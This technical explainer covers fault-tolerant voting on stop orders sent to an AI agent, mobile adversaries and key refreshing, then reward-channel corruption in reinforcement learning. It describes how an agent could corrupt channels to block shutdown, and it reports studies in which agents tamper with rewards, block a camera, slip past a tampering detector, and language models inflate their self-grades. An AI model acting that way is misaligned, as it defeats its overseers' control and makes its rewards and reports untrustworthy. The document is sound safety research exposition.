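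If the program keeps the same nine servers for months, the agent has months to find out which they are. Drawing a new sample every minute avoids this but gives a static adversary many more tries. If the adversary's 20 servers always carry "stop", the program has a 59% chance of halting the agent by mistake within an hour. Blocking a genuine order becomes harder, because the adversary has to hold a majority of every sample. It gets two majorities in a row only about once in 4,600 tries, so the program could wait for two "stop" majorities in a row before halting the agent. False stops would then happen about once every three days instead of once every 68 minutes, and a genuine order would usually take one extra minute.

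### Random choices in agreement protocols

Randomized agreement protocols can finish sooner than deterministic ones. How much sooner depends on what the adversary sees before it picks its targets. The figures below omit constant factors and assume a synchronous network and an adversary that can read every message and every machine's memory.

| Protocol and adversary | Rounds |
|---|---|
| Deterministic, either adversary | *f* + 1 |
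| Randomised, static adversary | log *n* |
| Randomised, adaptive adversary: best known protocol | the smaller of *f*² log *n* / *n* and *f* / log *n* |
| Randomised, adaptive adversary: lower limit for any protocol | *f*² / (*n* log *n*) |

When a quarter of the processes are corrupt, both figures for an adaptive adversary grow as *n* / log *n*. Increasing the number of processes from a thousand to a million then doubles the number of rounds against a static adversary and multiplies it by about 500 against an adaptive one. Protocols can withstand nearly the same number of faults in both cases. The limit is *f* < *n*/3 against an adaptive adversary, and the fast protocol for static adversaries comes arbitrarily close to that.

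The best protocol in the table is by Dufoulon and Pandurangan. Its processes repeatedly try to agree, and toss a shared coin when they are stuck. To make the coin, each process sends everyone a random pick of +1 or −1, and each takes the sign of the total. With 10,000 processes, the total is typically about 100 away from zero. An adaptive adversary waits for the picks and then corrupts processes on the winning side. If the total is +60, reversing 31 picks changes the sign. The corrupt processes can also send different picks to different receivers, so that the others disagree about the coin. But 50 corruptions can change the total by at most 100, and the total is more than 100 away from zero about 31% of the time. The adversary therefore needs a number of corruptions comparable to √*n* to have a good chance of spoiling one coin.

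The protocol divides the processes into committees, and a different committee tosses the coin in each phase. A corrupt process in one committee has no influence over the next committee's coin, so the adversary must corrupt more processes to interfere with each new coin. Eventually it runs out of corruptions, and a coin comes out the same for everyone. With some luck, that coin matches the value that some of the processes have already settled on.

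No protocol can do much better. Efron proved the lower limit in July 2026, about a year after Dufoulon and Pandurangan conjectured something close to it. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Fix all the random choices. The protocol is now deterministic, so an adversary can keep it undecided for *R* rounds by crashing at most one process in each round.
2. There are only about *n*<sup>*R*</sup> ways to schedule those crashes, up to a constant factor in the exponent. At least one schedule must therefore work for a share of about 1/*n*<sup>*R*</sup> of all random choices. Call the probability that it works *p*.
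3. An adaptive adversary can make an event of probability *p* happen by watching the random choices and corrupting, on average, about √(*n* log(1/*p*)) processes that would have led the run elsewhere.
4. Since log(1/*p*) is about *R* log *n*, the adversary needs about √(*nR* log *n*) corruptions. With *f* available, it can hold up the protocol for about *f*² / (*n* log *n*) rounds.

All of this assumes that the adversary can see everything inside an honest process. Efron notes that known protocols finish in a roughly constant number of rounds on average, even against an adaptive adversary, if the processes have private channels or can use cryptography against an adversary with limited computing power and no view of their memory. Randomness helps little with two or three control programs anyway, since a deterministic protocol that withstands two faults takes only three rounds.

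### Choosing after seeing the data

Statisticians make a similar distinction. Under *oblivious* contamination, the adversary decides which readings to falsify, and how, before anyone takes them. Under *adaptive* contamination, it sees all the true readings before deciding.

Seeing the readings helps an adversary a little with the five gauges, which read 96, 99, 101, 103 and 104. Suppose it wants the median at or below 100 and makes each gauge it corrupts report 0. If it chooses one gauge without seeing the readings, it succeeds three times in five. If it chooses two, it succeeds nine times in ten, failing only when it picks the two lowest. An adaptive adversary, which sees the readings first, always succeeds by corrupting one of the three highest.

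Adaptivity sometimes gives an adversary complete control over the output. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a program that receives a long list of fair coin tosses and answers "yes" if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. The program answers "yes" about 1% of the time, and an oblivious adversary can barely change that rate. But an adaptive adversary can count the heads and then get whichever answer it wants by changing at most 50 tosses.

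Blanc and colleagues asked whether another program can always do as well against the adaptive adversary as the original did against the oblivious one. They proved that one can in two broad cases: when the adversary can only add false data, and when the program uses the data only through estimated averages. Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved it for every standard type of corruption.

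The method is to collect many more readings than the original program needs, let the adversary corrupt them, and then run the program on a random subsample. For example, given a million coin tosses, the adversary can make the total number of heads an exact multiple of 100, but it does not know which 10,000 tosses the program will draw. The number of heads among those is random again, and it is a multiple of 100 about 1% of the time. The adversary has to act before the draw here, whereas the nine-server sample failed because it could act afterward.

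A year after the question was posed, Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, had found a task in which adaptive adversaries are strictly stronger. The task is to decide whether a set of noisy measurements, each a list of *d* numbers, has an average of zero or an average at least α away from zero, when the adversary controls a share ε of the measurements. When *d* is very large, the number of measurements needed is as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

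| Task | Oblivious adversary | Adaptive adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the average is zero | *d*ε³/α⁴ | *d*ε²/α⁴ |
| Estimate the average to within α | *d*/α² | *d*/α² |

The first task requires 1/ε times as many measurements against an adaptive adversary as against an oblivious one, or 100 times as many if the adversary controls 1% of them. The errors of the honest measurements add up to a small total in some random direction. An adaptive adversary sees these errors and can align its false measurements with that direction, which an oblivious adversary would have to guess.

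The two results are compatible because Blanc and Valiant allow the number of readings to grow. Their method turns a program that needs *n* readings into one that needs at most about *n*⁴, with further factors for accuracy and for the number of values a reading can take. The gap in mean testing is consistent with that bound. They restate mean testing as a task that takes *n* readings against an oblivious adversary and at least about *n*<sup>4/3</sup> against an adaptive one. They also found a larger gap in estimating the size of an unknown set when every value in the set is equally likely and an adversary deletes some of the data. If there are a million possible values, about a thousand readings are enough against an oblivious adversary, but an adaptive one can force the program to use about a million. Some growth is therefore unavoidable, and the two adversaries are equivalent only when the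 program can take the extra readings.

Canonne and colleagues suggest that, if oblivious adversaries really are weaker, hiding a machine-learning model's training data could partly defend against people who plant false examples in it. Blanc and Valiant conclude that keeping data private adds little robustness. Secrecy can greatly reduce the number of readings a program needs, but a program with enough readings can manage without it. The reduction may also be unachievable in practice, because the test that achieves it takes too long to run, and Canonne and colleagues give strong evidence that no fast test can achieve it.

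None of this helps a control program with fewer than ten channels, since it has no spare readings from which to draw a subsample. Blanc and Valiant's limit is proportional to

*n*⁴ (ln *k*)² / δ⁴,

where *k* is the number of values to which the adversary could change a reading and δ is the difference in behaviour that the designers accept. For five gauges that show whole numbers from 0 to 200, with δ = 0.1, this comes to about 176 million gauges, ignoring the constant. For five yes-or-no channels, it is about three million.

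The definitions also give different results when *n* is small. Blanc and Valiant's oblivious adversary alters the source of the readings, so "20% corrupt" means that each reading has a 20% chance of being false. Three or more of five readings are then false about 6% of the time, enough to control the median. Their adaptive adversary at 20% corrupts exactly one of the five readings, which is never enough to control the median. In a sample of thousands, both would falsify close to a fifth of the readings. With five channels, it is simpler to assume that the adversary sees everything and to count how many channels it can corrupt.

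### Corruption that moves or accumulates

A system that runs for years may suffer far more than *f* corruptions in total. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) models an adversary that behaves like a spreading computer virus. It can completely corrupt up to a fixed number of machines at once, and it can choose different ones at the start of each round. When it leaves a machine, that machine restarts from read-only memory with a clean copy of its software. Over time, the adversary can visit every machine, so no machine can be trusted for the whole life of the system, but most are honest at any given moment.

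This works only if repair keeps pace with infection. If it does not, the whole system eventually becomes infected, which Ostrovsky and Yung call "a hopeless case". Suppose a control program has nine channels and the adversary takes over one more each week. A majority vote withstands four corrupt channels, so it fails in the fifth week. If the operators restore every channel to a clean state at least once every three weeks, the adversary never holds more than three. In general, if the adversary takes over *r* channels a week and no corruption lasts longer than *T* weeks, it holds at most *rT* at once, and a majority vote needs *n* > 2*rT* channels in total. The operators do not have to detect corruption, because they can repair every channel on a fixed schedule.

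Repair also matters when corruption happens by chance. Suppose each of the nine channels has a 1% chance of being compromised in any week, independently of the others. Without repair, an average of 41% of channels are compromised after a year, and there is a 28% chance that at least five of the nine are compromised. If the operators clean all nine every four weeks, the chance that a majority is compromised at any point during the year is about one in 7,300.

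The adversary must not be able to corrupt the repair process. Ostrovsky and Yung assume a small amount of trusted hardware, because something must be able to restart a corrupt machine. If the adversary can change the image from which a channel restarts, each repair reinstalls the corruption.

### Machines that have just recovered

A machine that has just restarted runs the right software, but the adversary may have changed its stored data. If the control programs exchange values in rounds and *f* pebbles move in every round, each round has *f* corrupt processes and up to *f* recently corrupt ones.

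Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues (2016), in *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults*, worked out how many processes this requires by treating the recovered processes as mild faults. They started from an existing rule for protocols in which processes repeatedly exchange numbers, discard the extremes and average the rest:

*n* > 3*a* + 2*s* + *b*

Here *a* is the number of fully Byzantine processes, *s* is the number that may send false messages but send the same one to everyone, and *b* is the number with a fault obvious to all, such as sending nothing. The weights follow the earlier thresholds.

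The *f* processes under the adversary's control always count towards *a*. Where the recovered ones belong depends on what they know and what they send:

| Recovered process | Counts as | Processes needed | For *f* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows it was corrupt and stays silent for a round | *b* | *n* > 4*f* | 9 |
| Does not know, and sends everyone the same false value | *s* | *n* > 5*f* | 11 |
| Does not know, and sends messages that the adversary left behind | *a* | *n* > 6*f* | 13 |

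The system therefore needs *f* or 2*f* fewer processes if each one can detect its own recovery. An operator who restarts a control program on a schedule can meet this condition by having the program discard its memory and send nothing for one round after every restart.

*An Improved Approximate Consensus Algorithm in the Presence of Mobile Faults* (Tseng, 2017) lists protocols for exact agreement that use the same numbers of processes in these three settings, 4*f* + 1, 5*f* + 1 and 6*f* + 1. If the adversary can move only with the messages that processes send, as some viruses do, 3*f* + 1 processes are enough, as with faults that stay in place.

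Tseng's own protocol for approximate agreement reduces the number of processes required from 4*f* + 1 to 7*f*/2 + 1, rounded up, which is 15 instead of 17 when *f* = 4. A recovered process detects that it was corrupt in the previous round and broadcasts a confession, so the others ignore what it sent then. Each confession also shows that fewer false values remain, so the others can discard fewer extremes.

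Stored orders have the same problem. Suppose the six servers from the earlier example store a "stop" order and the adversary controls two at a time. After it moves, two servers are corrupt, two have recovered but lost the order, and two still hold it. A program that reads all six gets two replies of "stop", two of "continue" and two of "unknown". *Tight Mobile Byzantine Tolerant Atomic Storage* (2015) uses this count to prove that storage is impossible with *n* ≤ 3*f*, even when recovered servers can detect that they have just recovered.

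Even with enough processes, agreement has to be defined more weakly than before. *Agreement Protocols on an Arbitrary Network in the Presence of a Mobile Adversary* (Dowden, 2017) shows that if processes do not know when they have recovered, no protocol can guarantee agreement among all processes that are honest in the last round, even against a single mobile fault. The proof starts from a run with one outcome and changes the behaviour of the faulty processes in small steps, none of which can alter the outcome, until it reaches a run in which the honest source sent a different order.

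Protocols therefore guarantee agreement only among processes that were never corrupt. Dowden showed that this is possible with *n* > 6*f* and impossible with *n* ≤ 5*f*, and the protocol with 5*f* + 1 processes on Tseng's list later showed that *n* > 5*f* is enough. In Dowden's protocol, a different process settles close votes every two rounds, and only one of them needs to be honest during its turn. But if the adversary corrupts every process at some point during a run, the guarantee no longer applies to any of them. A shorter run gives the adversary less time to do this. A control program that has just recovered should request the result from the others before it acts.

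### Keys that the adversary has copied

If the agent copied a channel's signing key last month, it can still sign orders with that key after the operators have restarted and cleaned the channel. *Beyond Leaderless* treats crashes and Byzantine corruption differently when it counts faults. A crashed machine's secrets stay private, and the machine can recover, after which the adversary may crash another in its place. A machine the adversary has controlled counts as corrupt forever, because the adversary could have copied its keys. This means *f* has to cover every machine the adversary will ever control.

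Ostrovsky and Yung avoid this by changing the secrets regularly. Take the earlier example, in which the line 1 + 3*x* modulo 7 hides the value 1 and four machines hold its heights, 4, 0, 3 and 6. Suppose the value is part of a signing key that has to stay secret for years, and the adversary controls one machine at a time. It reads 4 from machine 1 this week and 0 from machine 2 next week. Only one line passes through both points, so the adversary can work out that the hidden value is 1.

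To prevent this, the machines add a new random line every week whose height at *x* = 0 is zero. They generate it jointly, so no machine knows the whole line. If the new line is 5*x*, the sum is 1 + 8*x*, which is 1 + *x* modulo 7, and the machines now hold 2, 3, 4 and 5. The hidden value is still 1. The adversary has an old 4 from machine 1 and a new 3 from machine 2, but these lie on different lines, so together they fit every possible hidden value equally well.

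The honest machines must erase their old numbers each week, because an adversary that found two old ones could still reconstruct the key. Ostrovsky and Yung point out that protection against a mobile adversary is impossible without erasure. The machines must also keep exchanging messages, since even a pause of a few rounds can let the adversary collect enough numbers of the same age.

### When some channels fall together

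The number *f* doesn't distinguish between channels, but the adversary may be able to corrupt some combinations and not others. An adversary that obtains a shared password can corrupt every channel that uses it, while one that could corrupt any three of the electronic channels may be unable to reach a technician in a locked building.

Designers can replace *f* with an adversary structure, which is a list of the sets of channels that the adversary could control at the same time. Every subset of a listed set is also on the list, because an adversary can always leave a channel alone. *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q^2 adversary structures* credits Hirt and Maurer with extending earlier results for *n* > 2*f* and *n* > 3*f* to such lists in 1997. The first condition becomes "no two sets on the list cover all the channels", and the second becomes "no three sets do".

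For a single control program with an honest source, the rule that replaces the majority vote is to accept a value if the channels that do not carry it form a set on the list. The true value always passes, because only corrupt channels fail to carry it. If a false value also passed, the channels that do not carry the true value and those that do not carry the false value would both be sets on the list. No channel carries both values, so these two sets would cover all the channels.

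Take the company's five channels, and number them in the order chat, database, console, phone line and technician. *Secure message transmission in the presence of a fully generalised adversary* (2015) gives a sample list that fits them: {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 5}. The largest set has three members, so with *f* = 3 the condition *n* > 2*f* fails, and a majority vote can go wrong. But any two of the three sets leave out at least one channel. Suppose the operators send "stop" and the adversary makes the chat system, the database and the console carry "continue":

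| Value | Channels that do not carry it | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| stop | 1, 2, 3 | yes |
| continue | 4, 5 | no |

The program halts the agent even though only two of its five channels carried an instruction to halt. It can do this because the phone line and the technician are never corrupt at the same time.

All three sets together cover the five channels. The theorems in that paper therefore imply that the operators cannot keep the order secret from the adversary if only they send messages, but they can if the control program replies.

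Agreement among several processes works the same way. Suppose there are seven processes, and the adversary can corrupt either processes 1, 2 and 3 together, because they run in the same cloud account, or any one of the other four alone. It can corrupt at most three at once, so *f* = 3, and *n* > 3*f* would require ten processes. Agreement is still possible with seven, because any three of the sets the adversary can corrupt cover at most five processes, for example {1, 2, 3}, {4} and {5}.

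A simple way to achieve it is to let process 1 represent the cloud account. Whichever set the adversary corrupts, at most one of processes 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7 is corrupt. If the order starts at one of these five, they can run the algorithm for one fault, which needs only four processes, and then send the result to processes 2 and 3. Those two adopt the majority value they receive. Because processes 1, 2 and 3 are corrupted together, they add no more fault tolerance than one process would, and do no more harm.

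Mizrahi and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Multivalued Consensus*, explain why three sets matter. Suppose every process sends its value to all the others, and each accepts a value if the processes that did not send it form a set on the list of sets the adversary could corrupt. If two honest processes accepted different values, three sets would be on the list: the processes that did not send the first process the value it accepted, those that did not send the second process the value it accepted, and the corrupt processes. If no three sets on the list cover every process, some process is outside all three. That process is honest and sent both values, which is impossible because an honest process sends everyone the same value.

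An accurate list never requires more processes than a count does. If the largest set has *f* members and *n* > 3*f*, no three sets can cover all *n* processes. The list helps when the large sets are few or overlap. It has to be complete, because an adversary that can choose its targets will look for a combination the designers missed. In the example with seven processes, if the list also includes the pairs {4, 5} and {6, 7}, then {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6, 7} cover everyone, and agreement becomes impossible without signatures. A design with *f* = 2 withstands the loss of any pair among the seven but not the loss of the cloud account. Without signatures, no design can withstand both, so the designers have to decide which is more likely.

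Lists can also make protocols send more data. According to Mizrahi and Wattenhofer, the best error-free deterministic protocol for a yes-or-no decision sends a number of bits that grows as *n*² when it relies on a count and as *n*³ when it relies on a list. They also proved that, for long messages, some lists that meet the three-set condition force every error-free protocol to send about *n*<sup>1/3</sup> times as much data as a count would require, or ten times as much for 1,000 processes. Synchronous protocols that accept a negligible chance of error avoid this increase. The length of the list also affects traffic when the participants compute on secret data. For one such setting, *Efficient General-Adversary Multi-Party Computation* (Hirt and Tschudi, 2013) reduced the traffic from growing as the cube of the number of sets on the list to growing in proportion to that number. With seven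 processes and a yes-or-no order, the traffic is small in all of these cases.

The list also has to account for processes the adversary takes over time. If nobody repairs the cloud account, an adversary that holds processes 1, 2 and 3 can take a fourth, so the list must include {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 5} and so on. Agreement is still possible, because any three of these sets leave out one process. The system then behaves like processes 4 to 7 with one fault among them. When the adversary takes a fifth process, the list must include {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 3, 6, 7}, which together contain every process. The operators have to repair the cloud account before that happens.

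## Corrupted reward channels: the same majority bound in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, called the reward, and learns over time to act in ways that bring more reward. The reward reaches the agent through a channel, such as a sensor, a scoring program or a human rating, and that channel can be corrupt. The agent is now the receiver, and its own actions determine which channel it reads next.

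*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, making it show the maximum reward. The paper also cites a real case from 2016, when an agent playing a boat-racing game scored highly by circling and hitting the same targets, but lost every race.

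### A decision process with false rewards

Their model has a set of states, a set of actions and a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next. Each state *s* has a true reward between 0 and 1, which measures what the designers want. A corruption function *C* turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

observed reward in *s* = *C*<sub>*s*</sub>(true reward in *s*)

*C*<sub>*s*</sub> turns every value into 1 in the shower and leaves the value unchanged in an honest state. An agent's *regret* is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the environment and behaved optimally.

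If any corruption function is possible, no agent can do well. Every environment has a mirror image that replaces each true reward *r* with 1 − *r* and adjusts the corruption function to keep the observed rewards the same. The agent sees the same things in both, so it acts the same way. If it earns a total true reward of *G* over *t* steps in the original, it earns *t* − *G* in the mirror image.

If *M* and *m* are the most and the least that any behaviour could earn in the original, the most that any behaviour could earn in the mirror image is *t* − *m*. The agent's regret is *M* − *G* in the original and (*t* − *m*) − (*t* − *G*) = *G* − *m* in the mirror image. The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, so the larger is at least (*M* − *m*)/2. For example, if the possible totals over 100 steps run from 10 to 90, an agent that earns 70 has a regret of 20 in the original and 60 in the mirror image.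 A total of 50 keeps the larger regret as small as possible, with a regret of 40 in both.

Everitt and colleagues prove, in what they call a no-free-lunch theorem, that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible. The proof resembles the one for four channels with two corrupt, where the same reports fitted two opposite orders. Nik Khah (2026) restates it in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* as a game with two buttons, one of which gives a point. A scorekeeper reports the results, and after four rounds the reports flip. Either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has started to lie, and the player could keep pressing forever without finding out which.

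### Two corrupt states are enough

Everitt and colleagues then limit the corruption by assuming that some states are known to be safe and that at most *q* of the others are corrupt. Their *q* plays the role of *f*, so *f* replaces it from here on. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can reach every state and stay there, and where states with high true rewards are common.

Even so, an agent can do almost as badly as possible. This is true of an agent that maximises observed reward, which will stand in the shower, and even of one that aims for true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence.

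Suppose there are 100 risky states, and the agent can jump from any of them to any other. The safe states all have the lowest reward, so the agent gains nothing by retreating to them. After visiting every state, the agent settles in X, the state with the highest observed reward. Suppose also that X is really worth 0.01, that the state with the lowest observed reward is really worth 1, and that the observed rewards of all other states are correct. The agent's observations are the same as before, so it still settles in X and earns 0.01 per step when it could have earned 1. With *N* risky states, the regret per step is 1 − 1/*N*.

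Only 2% of the risky states in this example are corrupt, but the honest ones do not help because each reports only its own reward. X has a single channel, so *n* is 1, and *n* > 2*f* fails if even one state may be corrupt. The earlier five-sensor example had the same weakness, since four sensors measured speed and only one measured position.

An agent with no other source of information can limit the damage by choosing at random. Everitt and colleagues analyse a *quantilising* agent, which picks a random state from all those whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there. With *f* corrupt states out of *N* and the best threshold, its regret per step is at most

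1 − (1 − √(*f*/*N*))².

For two corrupt states in 100, that is 0.26 instead of 0.99. Like reading a random sample of servers, the method works because the corrupt states are fixed before the draw. It also needs plenty of good states. The test used a grid of 25 squares, one of which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. With four good squares worth 0.9 each, Q-learning, a standard method, earned an average true reward of 0.009 per step, while the quantilising agent earned up to 0.77. With only one good square, the quantilising agent earned at most 0.38.

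### Observing one state from another

The other approach is to give each state more channels. Under *decoupled feedback*, an agent in one state can learn the reward of another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worth anything. Formally, an agent in state *s* sees a randomly chosen state *s*′ and a report of its reward, or a blank if *s*′ cannot be observed from *s*. A corrupt state is now one from which the agent may receive false reports about any state.

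Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with two states, at most one of which is corrupt. Rewards are 0 or 1, and each pair in the table gives the rewards of states 1 and 2, in that order.

| | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | True rewards that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled feedback | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary reward | (0, blank) | (blank, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the true rewards must be (0, 1), since any other pair would mean that both states are corrupt. With ordinary rewards, either report could be false, so the agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both to be false.

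Two observation points with one corrupt do not satisfy *n* > 2*f*. The agent succeeds here because the reports happen to agree, and *f* + 1 matching reports always include an honest one. If state 2 had reported (1, 1), the agent could not have told whether state 1 was worth 0 or 1.

### When the agent can learn the true reward

The general theorem says that an agent can learn every state's true reward in a finite expected time if it can travel between any two states and if, for each state *s*′, at least one of these holds:

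- the agent can observe the reward of *s*′ from a safe state, or
- it can observe the reward of *s*′ from more than 2*f* states, at most *f* of which are corrupt.

The proof assumes that a report from a safe state is true. When there are more than 2*f* reports, the majority is right for the same reason as in a vote on a stop order.

The agent must also be able to collect the reports. Let *D* be the greatest average number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the best route. An agent following that route reaches the state within 2*D* steps at least half the time. An agent that chooses at random among *k* actions follows the route for 2*D* steps with probability 1/*k*<sup>2*D*</sup>, so it reaches the state in at most 4*Dk*<sup>2*D*</sup> steps on average. Each visit shows it one of *N* states at random, and there are *N*² combinations of where it is and what it sees, so the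 whole search takes at most 4*Dk*<sup>2*D*</sup>*N*³ steps on average. With 25 states, four actions and *D* = 5, this is about 330 billion steps, so the bound is useful only for showing that the search ends, and a sensible agent would explore more efficiently.

Once an agent designed to maximize true reward knows the true rewards, it can act on them, and its regret per step falls to zero in the long run.

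The second condition is the *n* > 2*f* bound for one trusted receiver, with states in place of channels:

| Stop order | Reward |
|---|---|
| The operators' order | The true reward of state *s*′ |
| A channel | A state from which the agent can observe the reward of *s*′ |
| *n* channels | The number of such states |
| At most *f* corrupt channels | At most *q* corrupt states |
| The control program's majority vote | The agent's own majority vote |

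The safe state also fits the majority bound if the designers list the sets of channels that could be corrupt together. The condition *n* > 2*f* then becomes the requirement that no two of these sets cover all the observation points. A safe state guarantees this because it is in none of the sets.

Everitt and colleagues add that slightly weaker conditions would be enough if the agent learned along the way which states were corrupt. Suppose four states report on the shower and two of them may be corrupt, so the vote could tie. If a clear majority has already outvoted one of the four states' reports on the kitchen, the agent can ignore that state, which leaves three reports on the shower, at most one of them false.

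Whether the conditions hold depends on the kind of feedback:

| Feedback | Where the agent can observe a state's reward | Can it meet the conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | Only in that state | Only if no state is corrupt |
| Watching a supervisor act | In nearby states | Often not |
| Stories that convey human values | Almost anywhere | Yes |
| Occasional careful evaluations | In many places, including a safe laboratory | Yes |

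### What the theorem assumes

The environment sets *f* in this model. The corruption function never changes, so the agent can enter a corrupt state but cannot create one. If five states report on the shower and two are corrupt, the majority is right, but it may be wrong if the agent can break the sensor in a third. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent's actions can influence the corruption function, for example when an agent builds a "delusion box" that controls everything it observes.

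The theorem still does not apply even if the state includes the damage. Suppose a house has five rooms with accurate sensors, and the agent can sabotage all five sensors at once. Each room then has an intact and a sabotaged version, so there are ten states. Each room's reward can be observed from all ten, but five of them are corrupt, and the theorem requires the total to be more than twice the number of corrupt states. The proof also requires that the agent can return to the intact rooms, which it cannot do if the sabotage is irreversible. A safe room would help only if it stayed safe after the sabotage, and a delusion box that moved with the agent would leave no such room.

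The theorem also assumes that whether a report is false depends on where the agent is, rather than on what the report is about. This is reasonable for a sensor that short-circuits in the shower, but not for a supervisor who wrongly believes that robots should stand in showers. That supervisor will give the same bad advice in every room, so reports received in a hundred places provide no more independent evidence than a report received in one.

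Finally, the agent's objective must be to maximise true reward. An agent that maximises observed reward could take the same vote, correctly learn that the shower is worthless, and go there anyway because observed reward is highest there. The vote corrects the agent's beliefs but doesn't change its objective. In the earlier sections, the adversary could corrupt channels but not the aggregator. Here the agent is the aggregator, and a false value may increase the reward it maximises.

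To find the truth, a learner must also draw the right conclusion from its data, and language models sometimes fail to. Nik Khah gave them the two-button game with one verified record of a round's true reward. A scorekeeper who starts lying in this game lies in every later round, so the record is enough to tell whether the scorekeeper is lying. Qwen2.5-72B recognised every lying scorekeeper. But when nothing had changed and the record confirmed the scorekeeper's report, it called the scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time. It had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning, so newer models that can reason first may do much better.

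### Limiting the kind of corruption instead of the amount

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) studied agents that can tamper with any feedback they receive. In *REALab*, their simulated 3D world, the distance between two blocks stores the reward, and the agent can push the blocks. They also treat interference with an off switch as tampering.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents in this world. A supervisor gives each action an approval score that accounts for its long-term consequences. At every step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, performs one, and queries the score of the other.

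Suppose the agent can work, which deserves a score of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. If the agent receives scores for the actions it performs, working brings 1 and pressing brings 10, so it learns to press. With decoupled approval, an agent that presses half the time raises every score by 5 on average, whichever action the score is about. Working then averages 6 and pressing averages 5, so the agent learns to work. Uesato and colleagues proved that whenever tampering adds the same amount to every score, the average policy update is the same as it would be without tampering.

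This guarantee holds even if every score the agent sees is false, as long as tampering shifts all scores equally, so it does not require a majority of honest reports. If the button adds 10 only to scores for pressing, the method can fail. An agent that presses half the time then sees an average score of 5 for pressing and 1 for working. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and concede that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that a weaker guarantee holds if the agent rarely tries these actions. In this example, pressing looks worse than working if the agent presses less than a tenth of the time.

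They tested the method on a task in which the agent collects apples:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action performed | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, without the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% presumably reflects accidental knocks. Approval scores without decoupling accounted for most of the improvement. An agent trained on these scores looks only one step ahead, so it tampers when it happens to pass a block but has no reason to seek one out.

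The detector stopped 98% of the episodes of a separate agent that tampered. But the agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks a little at a time and tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes.

### When the agent's actions cause the corruption

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) models the case that Everitt and colleagues left open. Its agent can always tamper with the observed reward to make it 1, the maximum, while honest work brings at most *r*, which is less than 1. Working for one step therefore loses at least 1 − *r*, and the agent cannot make up the loss later because no reward can exceed 1. An agent that maximises observed reward will always tamper, however far ahead it looks.

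They then trained two small language models to do tasks and grade their own answers. When the grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B graded its summaries at about 0.95, although their measured quality was about 0.05. When an outside measure determined the reward, quality was about 0.20. Grades were still too high when they had no effect on the reward, but the excess fell from about 0.92 to 0.55. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even then, to influence whether people deploy it.

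Tampering can stop an agent from learning a task even when it earns very little reward. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They also earned reward for relieving artificial "needs", and some could press a button that reset these needs directly. The total reward from needs was capped, and on every layout he checked, solving the task earned more than any behaviour that left it unsolved. The best strategy was to press the button once or twice and then solve the task. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the button, but in only two of 80 with it. In further runs with a penalty of 0.1 per press, they learned it every time. A designer therefore cannot assume that an agent will learn the honest behaviour just because it earns the most reward.

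Some tampering takes several steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a small grid world in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera and then push in two boxes for twice the reward. The camera worked correctly until the agent blocked it, so a count of corrupt sensors made in advance would not have included it.

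Their method, MONA, trains the agent to look only one step ahead and adds a supervisor's forecast of how useful each action will be. The agent then had no reason to prepare for later tampering, and it did not interfere with the camera. The forecast must not depend on what happens next. When the researchers instead based approval in a separate loan application task on how a fixed copy of the model finished the job, the agent learned to pass that copy information it was supposed to leave out. MONA also does not prevent tampering that takes only one step.

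Another approach changes the agent's objective. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function, the program that calculates the reward, from tampering with the information that function receives. To prevent the first kind, an agent can judge every plan by its present reward function. A plan to rewrite that function to always give the maximum reward then scores badly, because the present function gives little reward to a future in which no work gets done. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) applies this idea to agents that learn from estimates of future reward. The agent can still gain by feeding its present function false information, for example by covering a sensor, so the second kind of tampering needs a separate remedy.

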